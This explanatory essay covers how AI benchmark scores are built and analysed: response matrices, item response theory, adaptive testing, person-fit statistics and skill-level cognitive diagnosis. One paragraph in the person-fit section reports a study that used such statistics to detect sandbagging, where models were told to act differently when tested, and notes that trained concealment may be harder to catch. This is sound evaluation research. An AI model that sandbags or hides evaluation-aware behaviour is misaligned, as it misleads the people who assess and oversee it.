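# Diagnosing what AI models know: what lies behind a benchmark score

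## What a benchmark score records and what it discards

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators give an AI model to measure some ability. Each item has a rule for marking the answer. Evaluators test language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, on hundreds of benchmarks, and the published result is usually one number, the percentage of items the model got right. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice with draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, treats such tests as a common measuring instrument, most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

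*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a well-known benchmark of 2,500 questions in dozens of fields, from mathematics to the humanities. Subject experts around the world wrote the questions after leading models had scored above 90% on popular older benchmarks. Every question is multiple-choice or short-answer and has an easily verified answer, so a machine can mark it.

A program marks a multiple-choice item by comparing the chosen letter with the key, and a programming task by running the model's code against a set of tests. Short written answers are harder to mark, since "0.5" and "one half" should both count, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade them. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise checking a sample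 of automated marks against human judgement. Some marks will still be wrong, and they count towards the score like any others.

The marks form a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix and uses Yᵢⱼ for the mark of model i on item j. The mark is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It can be a fraction, where the benchmark gives partial credit or the evaluator averages several attempts, and it is blank where the model never saw the item. With m items, the accuracy of model i is the average of its row:

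accuracy of model i = (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + Yᵢₘ) / m

A model that sees a question and declines to answer it (an abstention) gets a 0 rather than a blank, so the question still counts in the denominator. The average of each column is the share of models that solved that item, which is a first rough measure of how easy the item is.

### Two models with four right answers

Take an invented benchmark of six items, two models, and twenty other models for comparison.

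| Item | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Other models right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | 20 |
| 2. Chemical symbol for potassium | K | K | K | 20 |
| 3. Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | George Eliot | George Eliot | 18 |
| 4. 17 × 23 | 391 | 391 | 381 | 17 |
| 5. Number of ways to partition a set of five objects | 52 | 32 | 52 | 5 |
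| 6. Year Kiribati joined the United Nations | 1999 | 1979 | "I don't know" | 4 |

In the response matrix, A's row is 1 1 1 1 0 0 and B's is 1 1 1 0 1 0. Both average 4/6, or 67%. Fifteen possible rows of six marks have that average, and a leaderboard would show the same number for all of them.

Someone who wants help with multiplication might prefer A, and someone with a counting problem might prefer B, though one item each is far too little evidence for either choice. The average also treats all items as equal. Seventeen of the other models could multiply 17 by 23 and only five could count the partitions, so B solved a hard item and missed an easy one. B may be the more able model and have slipped on item 4, or it may have guessed on item 5. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together, is the standard tool for analyzing such patterns.

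Each mark here comes from one attempt. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so B might answer 52 this time and 50 the next. A model that always solves four of the six items and never solves the other two has an expected accuracy of 67%. A model with a two-in-three chance of solving each item has the same expected accuracy, but it would be much more frustrating to work with.

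On the Kiribati question, A gave a year for the country's independence as flatly as it had given Canberra, while B declined to answer. Both get 0, although only A's answer could mislead somebody. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that most evaluations, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, use right-or-wrong accuracy as their main metric, with no credit for "I don't know". *Humanity's Last Exam* also reports calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its results, but this doesn't affect the main score.

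A score of zero on a question can have several causes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs, because a model may have misread the instructions, made a formatting error or subtly refused. A model can fail in any of these ways even when it knows the answer.

### What it means for a model to know something

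Leaderboard readers and many researchers tend to take a score of 1 to mean that the model knows the answer. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition in the field is that a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues link much of this work to a 2019 fill-in-the-blank protocol that uses sentences such as "The capital of Germany is __". They point out that a model may fill that blank with Berlin but answer Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __", which makes it unclear what the model knows.

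At least four things could count as knowing, and a model can have one without the others:

- It gives the fact when someone asks once.
- It gives the fact every time, in every reasonable wording.
- It recognises the fact, for instance by picking Canberra from a list, even if it would not have produced the name unaided.
- It can tell whether it has the fact, so that it answers when it does and holds back when it does not.

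Accuracy on a test that asks each question once, without answer options, measures the first of these. A multiple-choice test comes closer to measuring recognition. B's abstention on Kiribati is, on its own, only weak evidence of the fourth, since a model that declined questions at random would sometimes decline ones it couldn't answer.

Philosophers have usually wanted more than a correct answer. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and tried some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. On a strict definition, where a belief must be true and consistent with everything else the model believes, it fails to know that platypuses are mammals. On a pragmatic one, where the belief has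 to lead to correct predictions most of the time, it knows. (Plenty of people would give the same four answers, which may count against the strict definition as much as against the model.)

The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. These were opinions about the models of 2024, and the two groups disagreed partly because they favoured different definitions. A tester can measure each of the four senses above without settling who is right or whether models have beliefs, and from here on "know" means one of those four.

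### From total scores to diagnosis

Schools and examination boards met the same problem with people. A total mark ranks candidates well enough, but two candidates with the same mark may need different lessons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes how psychologists developed item response theory to separate true ability from the difficulty of the test, while education systems built statistical methods for comparing learners across tests and over time. Diagnostic models went further by estimating which of several skills each person had mastered. The software package *Data Sets for Psychometric Modeling* includes one data set from this work, the answers of 2,922 people to 28 items of an English examination. It is a response matrix like the one above, but tall and narrow. AI benchmarks tend to have a few dozen rows and thousands of columns, so the methods are hard to apply unchanged.

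In language-model research, an early move in this direction was CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from the way engineers test software. The tester draws up a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. Its columns are three kinds of test:

- simple cases with known answers;
- changes that should leave the model's output alone, such as swapping one city for another;
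- changes that should push the output in a known direction, such as adding an insult to a complaint.

Templates generate many cases for each cell, and the tester gets a failure rate per cell in place of one accuracy.

The tested systems included two models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. As in the invented example above, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 91.1% and 91.3%, but their weaknesses differed. On pairs where one question asked about a person's life before becoming, say, an agent and the other asked about life afterward, BERT got every pair wrong and RoBERTa got every pair right. On pairs that contrasted being an advisor with having been one, RoBERTa failed 96.8% of the time and BERT 61.8%.

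There is reason to be cautious about the exact failure rates. Test cases from one template are near copies of each other, so a failure rate of 100% may reflect a single weakness observed many times, and it doesn't show how often that weakness matters in use. There is better evidence that CheckList is useful in practice, since a team responsible for a commercial sentiment-analysis product used it and found new bugs, even though they had already tested the product extensively.

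### Publishing answers item by item

CheckList requires somebody to write new tests, but existing answers can also be informative if evaluators keep them. Every benchmark run fills a row of the response matrix, and evaluators routinely discard the row once they have its average. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that evaluators should publish the row by default, together with the items, the test conditions and the model's responses. An outsider who sees only averages cannot tell whether scores are rising because models have improved, because the questions have become too easy, or because test questions leaked into training data.

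Jiang and colleagues' best illustration is task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, which tests basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, adds similar facts about other animals, and asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models got them right. The groups largely matched the correct answers, with all 240 "sheep" items in one group and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items in another. The models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, which has little to do with deduction and which no average could have revealed. The finding bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains, interpreting "430 of 500 questions" as "strong reasoning ability" is a much larger leap than using it to predict results on more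 questions of the same kind.

Jiang and colleagues assembled an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that publication is feasible. They also answer two objections. The first is that published items will end up in training data. They reply that developers can filter out known questions more easily than unknown ones, and that benchmark authors can hold items back, restrict access or delay release. The filtering argument assumes that developers want to filter. Holding items back protects the test better, but fewer people can then check it. Their answer to the second objection, that publishing takes extra work, is stronger. The responses already exist, so publishing them means converting, checking and uploading files, although Jiang and colleagues grant that a shared archive needs sustained effort from many people.

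Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. Reports typically give a model, a benchmark's name and a score. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. So the average score can depend on who ran the test and how.

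Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has a public response matrix that, in June 2026, covered 19 systems and 1,792 of the benchmark's items. The lab prints a few answers to each of six sample items, and the marks for those answers are a small part of the matrix. The percentages are the share of tested systems that solved each item. A dash means that the lab prints no answer, either because the system wasn't tested on the item or because the sample leaves its answer out.

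| System | Item 1 (0%) | Item 2 (0%) | Item 3 (0%) | Item 4 (44%) | Item 5 (78%) | Item 6 (100%) | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup AI Ensemble | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.522 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | – | – | 1 | – | 1 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0.395 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | 0.297 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.291 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0.181 |
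| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | – | – | – | – | 0 | – | 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 0 | – | – | – | 0.165 |

It would be a mistake to rank the systems by their row averages. Only 39% of the cells in the full matrix hold a mark, or seven or eight systems per item, and the rows cover different items, so a system that happened to face easier questions will have a higher average. Column averages have a similar problem. The 100% on item 6 is weak evidence that the item is easy, because the only answer shown comes from one of the strongest systems. Two systems outside this excerpt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2, have row averages of exactly 0, while closely related systems score 0.165 and 0.241. The zeros could as easily reflect a handful of hard items or a fault in the records as a lack of knowledge.

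The lab withholds the questions because the benchmark's owners restrict access to them. But it publishes the systems' answers, and several of these restate much of the question, so withholding the questions protects them less than it appears to.

The larger limitation is coverage. For the newest models, outsiders can often get only the average score. In October 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* held 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items. Of the systems in it with a known release date, 274 came out in 2024 and 68 in 2026. The OpenAI model with responses to the most items was GPT-3.5.

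## Estimating ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers

Item response theory treats each mark in the response matrix as the outcome of a chance event. The chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability and on the properties of the item. In the most widely used version, the two-parameter model, it is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the ability of the model, a single number for the whole test.
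- b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success.
- a is the discrimination of the item, or how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes b.

For a model of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, if the item's discrimination is 2. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62.

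| Ability of the model | Chance of success, a = 2 | Chance of success, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The two items are equally difficult, but a right answer to the first is much better evidence that a model is strong.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ability scale has no natural origin or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts have to fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the analysis, so the same model would get a lower number if it were analyzed with stronger models.

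### When the total score is enough

Suppose an evaluator already knows the properties of the items and wants to estimate a model's ability. The natural choice is the θ that makes the model's row of marks most probable. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, score language models in this way, with an adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of the row is the product of the probabilities of its marks. Some algebra turns that product into

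exp(θ · Σ aⱼYⱼ) × exp(−Σ aⱼbⱼYⱼ) × Π (1 − Pⱼ)

where Yⱼ is the mark on item j (1 or 0) and Pⱼ is the chance of success on it. The second factor does not contain θ, so it has no effect on which θ fits best. The third does not contain the marks, so it is the same for every model that took the test. The marks affect the estimate only through the sum in the first factor:

a₁Y₁ + a₂Y₂ + … + aₘYₘ

This is the number of right answers, each weighted by its item's discrimination. If all items discriminate equally, it is the total score times a constant, and knowing which items were answered correctly adds nothing to the ability estimate. Statisticians call the total score a sufficient statistic in that case.

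With equal discriminations, the invented models A and B get exactly the same ability estimate, even though B solved the hard partition question and missed the easy multiplication, while A did the reverse. This is because B's failure on the easy item lowers its estimate as much as its success on the hard one raises it. If the partition question has a discrimination of 2, the multiplication 0.5 and the other items 1, A's weighted score is 3.5 and B's is 5, so B is ahead. If the partition question and the multiplication swapped discriminations, A would be ahead by the same margin.

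Difficulty does matter when models have answered different items, as in the incomplete public matrix for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. A model that solves 50% of a set of items with difficulty 1 has an estimated ability of 1, while a model that solves 70% of a set with difficulty −1 has a higher percentage but a lower estimated ability, about −0.15.

The questions in a real benchmark rarely have even roughly equal discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight safety benchmarks they analysed, and statistical tests ruled out equal discrimination in all eight. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found across seven sets of benchmark results that the more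 discrimination varied between questions, the more the ranking of models by estimated ability differed from their ranking by accuracy.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks, both by accuracy and by estimated ability. Depending on the benchmark, 23% to 31% of the models moved by more than ten places between the two rankings. The rest moved ten places or fewer, which is a small change among 3,000 models. Accuracy therefore gives a good approximation to the overall order, and the weighting mainly matters for choosing between models that rank close together, including those with identical accuracy.

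### Lucky guesses and unanswerable questions

In the two-parameter model, a very weak model's chance of success falls towards zero and a very strong model's rises towards 100%. On a four-option question even random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and on a question with an ambiguous wording the best model may often fail. The four-parameter model adds a floor and a ceiling:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

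Here c is the guessing rate and d is the upper limit, which some researchers call feasibility. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model, and setting c to 0 as well gives the two-parameter model. For the item with a = 2 and b = 0, setting c to 0.25 and d to 0.95 would lower the chance of success at ability 1 only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87. At ability −3, it would raise the chance from almost 0 to 0.25.

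With a floor, no fixed weighting of the right answers contains all the information about ability. A right answer on an item far above a model's level may well be luck, so it counts for little. If the floor is 0.25 and the model's chance of success is 0.27, the item gets about a tenth of its full weight in the estimate. If the partition question had been multiple-choice, B's right answer would have made up less for the missed multiplication, and with otherwise equal items A would have had the higher estimate.

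Extra parameters can also make a fit less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used two standard criteria that penalise complexity to compare the versions on the eight safety benchmarks, where models wrote out their responses. One criterion favoured adding a guessing rate on only one benchmark and never favoured adding an upper limit. The other criterion favoured neither addition on any benchmark. The case for a guessing rate is much stronger for multiple-choice benchmarks.

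### Fitting abilities and items together

An evaluator usually starts with the marks, knowing neither the abilities nor the item properties. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. With the abilities, one could fit a curve of success against ability for each item, and with those curves, one could find the ability that best explains each row of marks. Many fitting methods therefore alternate between the two. They start with rough abilities, fit the items, use the items to improve the abilities, and repeat until the predictions stop improving.

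The classical method, marginal maximum likelihood, fits the items before it estimates each model's ability. It does this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve and averaging over that curve. This assumption is reasonable for a large group of schoolchildren but more doubtful for a collection of language models.

Some items have no finite fitted value for discrimination or difficulty. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, with infinite discrimination. If all the models solve an item, its fitted difficulty is minus infinity. Both cases are more common when there are few models.

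### Finding items that do not separate models

An item with a discrimination near zero adds almost nothing to an ability estimate, and its difficulty means little because a nearly flat curve doesn't cross 50% at a clear point. Such items are worth checking, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had wrong answer keys.

Items that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones are worse. Suppose the answer key wrongly listed 381 for 17 × 23. Models that multiply correctly would get a 0, and B, which answered 381, would get a 1. The fitted curve should slope downwards, but Hofmann and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both prevent this with a common constraint that discrimination cannot be negative. The reversed item then gets a discrimination near zero, like items that are merely useless. An evaluator can detect the reversal by correlating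 the marks on the item with the models' total scores.

Before fitting, Li and colleagues discarded items for which this correlation was below 0.1, along with items that more than 95% of models solved. This makes the fit more stable, but an evaluator who wants to repair a benchmark should read the discarded items first.

### Choosing the next question

A strong model learns nothing new about itself from a string of easy questions, and neither does the evaluator. The amount an item contributes to the precision of an ability estimate is its Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model is

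I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item's information is largest where the model has an even chance of success. At that point, an item with discrimination a = 2 has an information of 1, sixteen times the 0.0625 of an item with a = 0.5. But even a highly discriminating item is of little use if its difficulty is far from the model's ability. For a model two units above the item's difficulty, the item with a = 2 has an information of only 0.07. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 requires 25 items with a = 2 or 400 with a = 0.5, even if the model has an even chance on every item.

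Computerised adaptive testing uses this to pick each question in the light of the answers so far. The procedure of Li and colleagues, called ATLAS, works as follows:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0 and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate from all the answers so far.
3. Compute the information of every unused item at the new estimate, and ask one of the top five, chosen at random so that the test doesn't lean on one type of item.
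4. Repeat the last two steps until the standard error falls below a set threshold, with at least 30 items and at most 500.

ATLAS needed between 30 and 89 items per benchmark on average. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 items differed by 0.157 on average from estimates based on all the items, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3.

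Hofmann and colleagues applied adaptive testing to models still in training, where it is especially well suited because ability changes so much. In a simulated training run, the most informative HellaSwag items were very easy ones at the beginning and very hard ones at the end. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, their method gave steadier training curves than a random sample with fifty times as many items. It also predicted more accurately how models would rank on a related benchmark. The researchers attributed the better predictions mostly to scoring by ability and the steadier curves mostly to the choice of items.

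Adaptive testing reduces the number of questions each model must answer, but somebody must run many models on every item before the first adaptive test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, warns that an adaptively chosen subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, so its results need correction. The raw percentage is useless because a good adaptive test chooses questions so that every model gets about half of them right. The advantage over random selection also shrinks as the number of items grows. With 50 items, random selection recovered full scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight safety benchmarks. For an evaluator who can run a few hundred questions, a random sample may be the simpler and safer option.

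### Answer patterns that do not fit

Ability estimates discard information about which items a model solved, and person-fit statistics recover some of it. For example, a test might have four items with difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. A model that solves only the two easy items and a model that solves only the two hard ones would both have an estimated ability of 0. At that ability, the first pattern has a probability of 41% and the second has a probability of 0.1%.

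The usual statistic, l_z, puts this comparison on a standard scale. Let l be the logarithm of the probability of the model's pattern. Then

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

where the expected value and standard deviation are those for a model of the estimated ability that behaves as the formula predicts. The first model has an l_z of 0.9 and the second has −4.5. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is too odd for the ability. In human testing the cause might be cheating or carelessness.

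*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a statistic of this kind to models on medical benchmarks, topic by topic, and flagged values below −1.96. Flagged cases occurred at all levels of accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed them. They were more common among weak models, and the cases with the oddest patterns tended to include several unexpected correct answers on hard items. The paper attributes this to sensitivity to question format, but lucky guesses could produce much the same pattern.

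The −1.96 threshold is questionable because it comes from the standard normal distribution, which l_z doesn't follow when ability is estimated, as it always is in practice. The statistician Snijders showed this in 2001, according to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by setting their threshold from real models, at the level that one in ten of them would fail.

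They then tested whether person-fit could detect sandbagging, where a model behaves differently because it recognises an evaluation. They gave models hidden instructions to be as cautious as possible under test. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when the extra caution applied only to one category of harmful request, 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every item. The lower rate makes sense because a uniformly more cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability, so detecting the change requires an earlier estimate for comparison. The researchers warn that models trained to hide the change might be harder to catch than models only instructed to make it.

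### What PSN-IRT found in eleven benchmarks

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks. One maps each language model's identity to an ability, and the other maps each item's identity to its four properties. The four-parameter formula combines these into a chance of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to match the predictions to the marks. PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of the marks held back from training, compared with 72% for the best conventional fitting method.

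Zhou and colleagues measured saturation by the slope of each item's curve at the best model's ability level. Where the curve is flat, a better model would hardly score higher. Slopes were low on most of the benchmarks and lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, left the most room for higher scores.

The maximum item difficulty was also too low. Even in the harder benchmarks, some items had difficulties around 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. A model with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. The strong models in the study were from the generation of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, so these items would separate today's best models even less.

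No benchmark did well on every measure of item quality. Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, ranked first overall but ninth of eleven for feasibility. Multiple-choice benchmarks had predictably high guessing rates, but the rates for some items were so high that Zhou and colleagues suspected the answers had leaked into training data. They attributed the low feasibility of GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, another science benchmark, to vague or underspecified questions. The statistics alone don't establish either explanation. For example, a question that good models fail for no visible reason may be vague, or it may require knowledge they happened to lack.

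The results also show why discrimination alone is a poor guide to choosing items. GSM8K ranked second for discrimination but last for Fisher information, because its items sharply separated weak models from strong ones but were too easy to distinguish among the strong ones. When Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information, the rank correlation between the strong models' scores and human preferences was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full set. However, this comparison covers only seven models, which form 21 pairs, and the increase amounts to agreement on 20 pairs instead of 13. The item estimates also came from the same small group of models, so the subset still needs to be tested on new ones.

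### Can the estimates be trusted?

PSN-IRT estimated four properties for each item from at most twelve right-or-wrong marks. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates correlated well with the originals (0.74 to 0.95). But every refit used the same twelve models, and a different twelve might have given quite different results. I am therefore not confident in the guessing rate of any single item, though the averages over thousands of items are more credible.

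*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader objections. Standard fitting tools were developed for human examinations. Benchmark data often cover few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. Real data show these patterns to varying degrees. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results for AI agents, the fitted abilities were roughly bell-shaped but had a long tail of weak performers.

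Clusters arise partly because many models are related, such as different sizes of one design or variants with different further training. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Ten near-copies add ten rows to the response matrix but little more information than one, so the effective number of models is smaller than the number of rows. An item that happens to suit a large family of strong models can also appear more discriminating than it is.

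Nobody knows the true abilities of real models, so Jiang, Kwon and colleagues used simulations. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three versions of the theory, and checked how well four fitting methods recovered the original values. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, a slower sampling method (Markov chain Monte Carlo), a faster approximation (variational inference) and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become too computationally demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models or the distribution of their abilities was far from a bell curve.

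This combination is awkward because evaluators usually have large benchmarks and few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues still see a use for the theory, but they consider it trustworthy only when evaluators have enough models for the claim in question and run diagnostic checks. They treat rankings, predicted scores and item properties as separate claims, any of which can fail on its own.

Some such checks already exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, and measured how well the same items discriminated in the other. On two of the benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination, so most of it had been due to chance. A small change, adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones, raised the figures to 68% and 76%, though a sizeable part of the discrimination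 was still lost. To deal with the problem of related models, Li and colleagues left whole model families out of the fitting and tested on them afterwards. They report that the item properties carried over reasonably well.

In May 2026, Qu and colleagues published a framework that addresses the computing problem by replacing the original fitting task with a series of simpler least-squares problems. It solves each one by updating discriminations, difficulties and abilities in turn. On six benchmarks with 2,211 models and between 541 and 12,032 items, it ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. A standard package, mirt, failed to reach a solution on the four largest benchmarks. Qu and colleagues also prove that their procedure converges to a solution and that, if the two-parameter model is right, the success probabilities determine the order of the abilities.

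Neither proof helps much when there are few models and many items, because an evaluator with a dozen models cannot estimate the success probabilities well. The framework also does not yet provide error bounds for its results, and its tests on real data used 140 models or more. It does make large analyses practical where the data exist.

More data would not correct the errors caused by two remaining assumptions. One is that a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this from more than 4,000 models' results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. If ten questions are variations on one, a model that solves the first will probably solve the rest, and a method that counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will overstate its precision. An adaptive test that uses such a method would then stop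 too early.

The two-parameter model also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, this implies that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. The two-parameter model therefore can't represent a model that is better than another at counting problems but worse at multiplication. The paper's alternative places models and items on a map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of success, so two equally able models can have different strengths. The map shows that such differences exist but doesn't name them. To name them, an evaluator needs a statistical model with separate skills.

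## Breaking a score into named skills

Cognitive diagnosis is a family of methods from educational testing that estimates which skills a test-taker has. Besides the response matrix, it needs a second table, the Q-matrix, with a row for every item and a column for every skill. A cell holds 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator fits a statistical model to both tables and gets a skill profile for each test-taker, with one estimate per named skill.

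Suppose the task in one item is to find x when a right-angled triangle has sides of length x, x + 1 and x + 2. Pythagoras' theorem gives x² + (x + 1)² = (x + 2)², which simplifies to x² − 2x − 3 = 0, so x is 3. Setting up the equation takes geometry and solving it takes algebra, so the item's row in the Q-matrix has a 1 in the columns for both skills.

A classic rule for linking skills to answers is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It treats every skill as either mastered or not mastered:

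P(correct) = 1 − s, if the test-taker has mastered every skill the item requires

P(correct) = g, otherwise

Here s is the chance of slipping and g is the chance of guessing right. Let s be 10% and g be 20% for the triangle item, and suppose all four profiles are equally likely at the start. The table shows how the probabilities change when a model gets the triangle item wrong and then a pure algebra item right, with the same s and g.

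| Skills mastered | Chance of solving the triangle item | Probability of this profile after the wrong answer | Probability after the right algebra answer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Algebra only | 20% | 32% | 64% |
| Geometry only | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Neither | 20% | 32% | 14% |

After the wrong answer, the model almost certainly lacks a skill, but algebra and geometry are equally likely to be missing. The second answer raises the probability that it has mastered algebra from 36% to 72%. It also lowers the probability that it has mastered geometry from 36% to 22%, because if the model knows algebra, a lack of geometry probably explains the wrong answer.

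### Why unnamed abilities are hard to interpret

Multidimensional item response theory also gives each model several abilities, but in its basic form nobody specifies which items need which ability. With two abilities, the chance of success depends on the sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, adjusted for difficulty and put through the same S-shaped curve.

Suppose a model has abilities (3, 1) and an item has weights (2, 0), so the sum is 6. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives about (2.83, −1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), and the sum is still 6. The same rotation leaves every other prediction unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. But the item, which depended only on the first ability, now depends equally on both. An analyst who had named the first ability "algebra" from such items might need a different name after the next run.

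A Q-matrix with enough zeros prevents this, because a rotation would make items depend on skills that the table says they don't need.

### One hundred skills from five benchmarks

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, applied cognitive diagnosis to 3,811 language models and 9,523 items. The items came from MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The method, which dates from October 2026, builds its Q-matrix automatically:

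1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads each question and lists the skills it requires. This produced 13,276 different phrases, with an average of 2.9 per item.
2. A program converts each phrase into a vector that represents its meaning, and merges similar phrases until 100 clusters remain.
3. An item gets a 1 for every cluster that contains at least one of its phrases. After merging, the average item has 1.5 skills.

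The statistical model is a neural version of cognitive diagnosis:

P(correct) = sigmoid(f(α(θ − d) ⊙ q))

- θ is the language model's mastery of each skill, from 0 to 1.
- d is the item's difficulty on each skill, and α is its discrimination. SkillEval predicts both from the item's text, so it can also handle new items.
- q is the item's row in the Q-matrix. Multiplying by it (⊙) removes the skills that the item doesn't require.
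- f is a small neural network without negative weights, so higher mastery of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success. The sigmoid turns the output into a probability.

Mastery is now a matter of degree, and the network can learn how skills combine. One BBH item about trading books required keeping track of the events and the objects. Models with high estimates for both skills solved it 74% of the time, and models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which. DINA's "and" rule would fit this item fairly well. It would be badly wrong for an IFEval item that involved a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu, because models with only the word-count skill solved that item 97% of the time.

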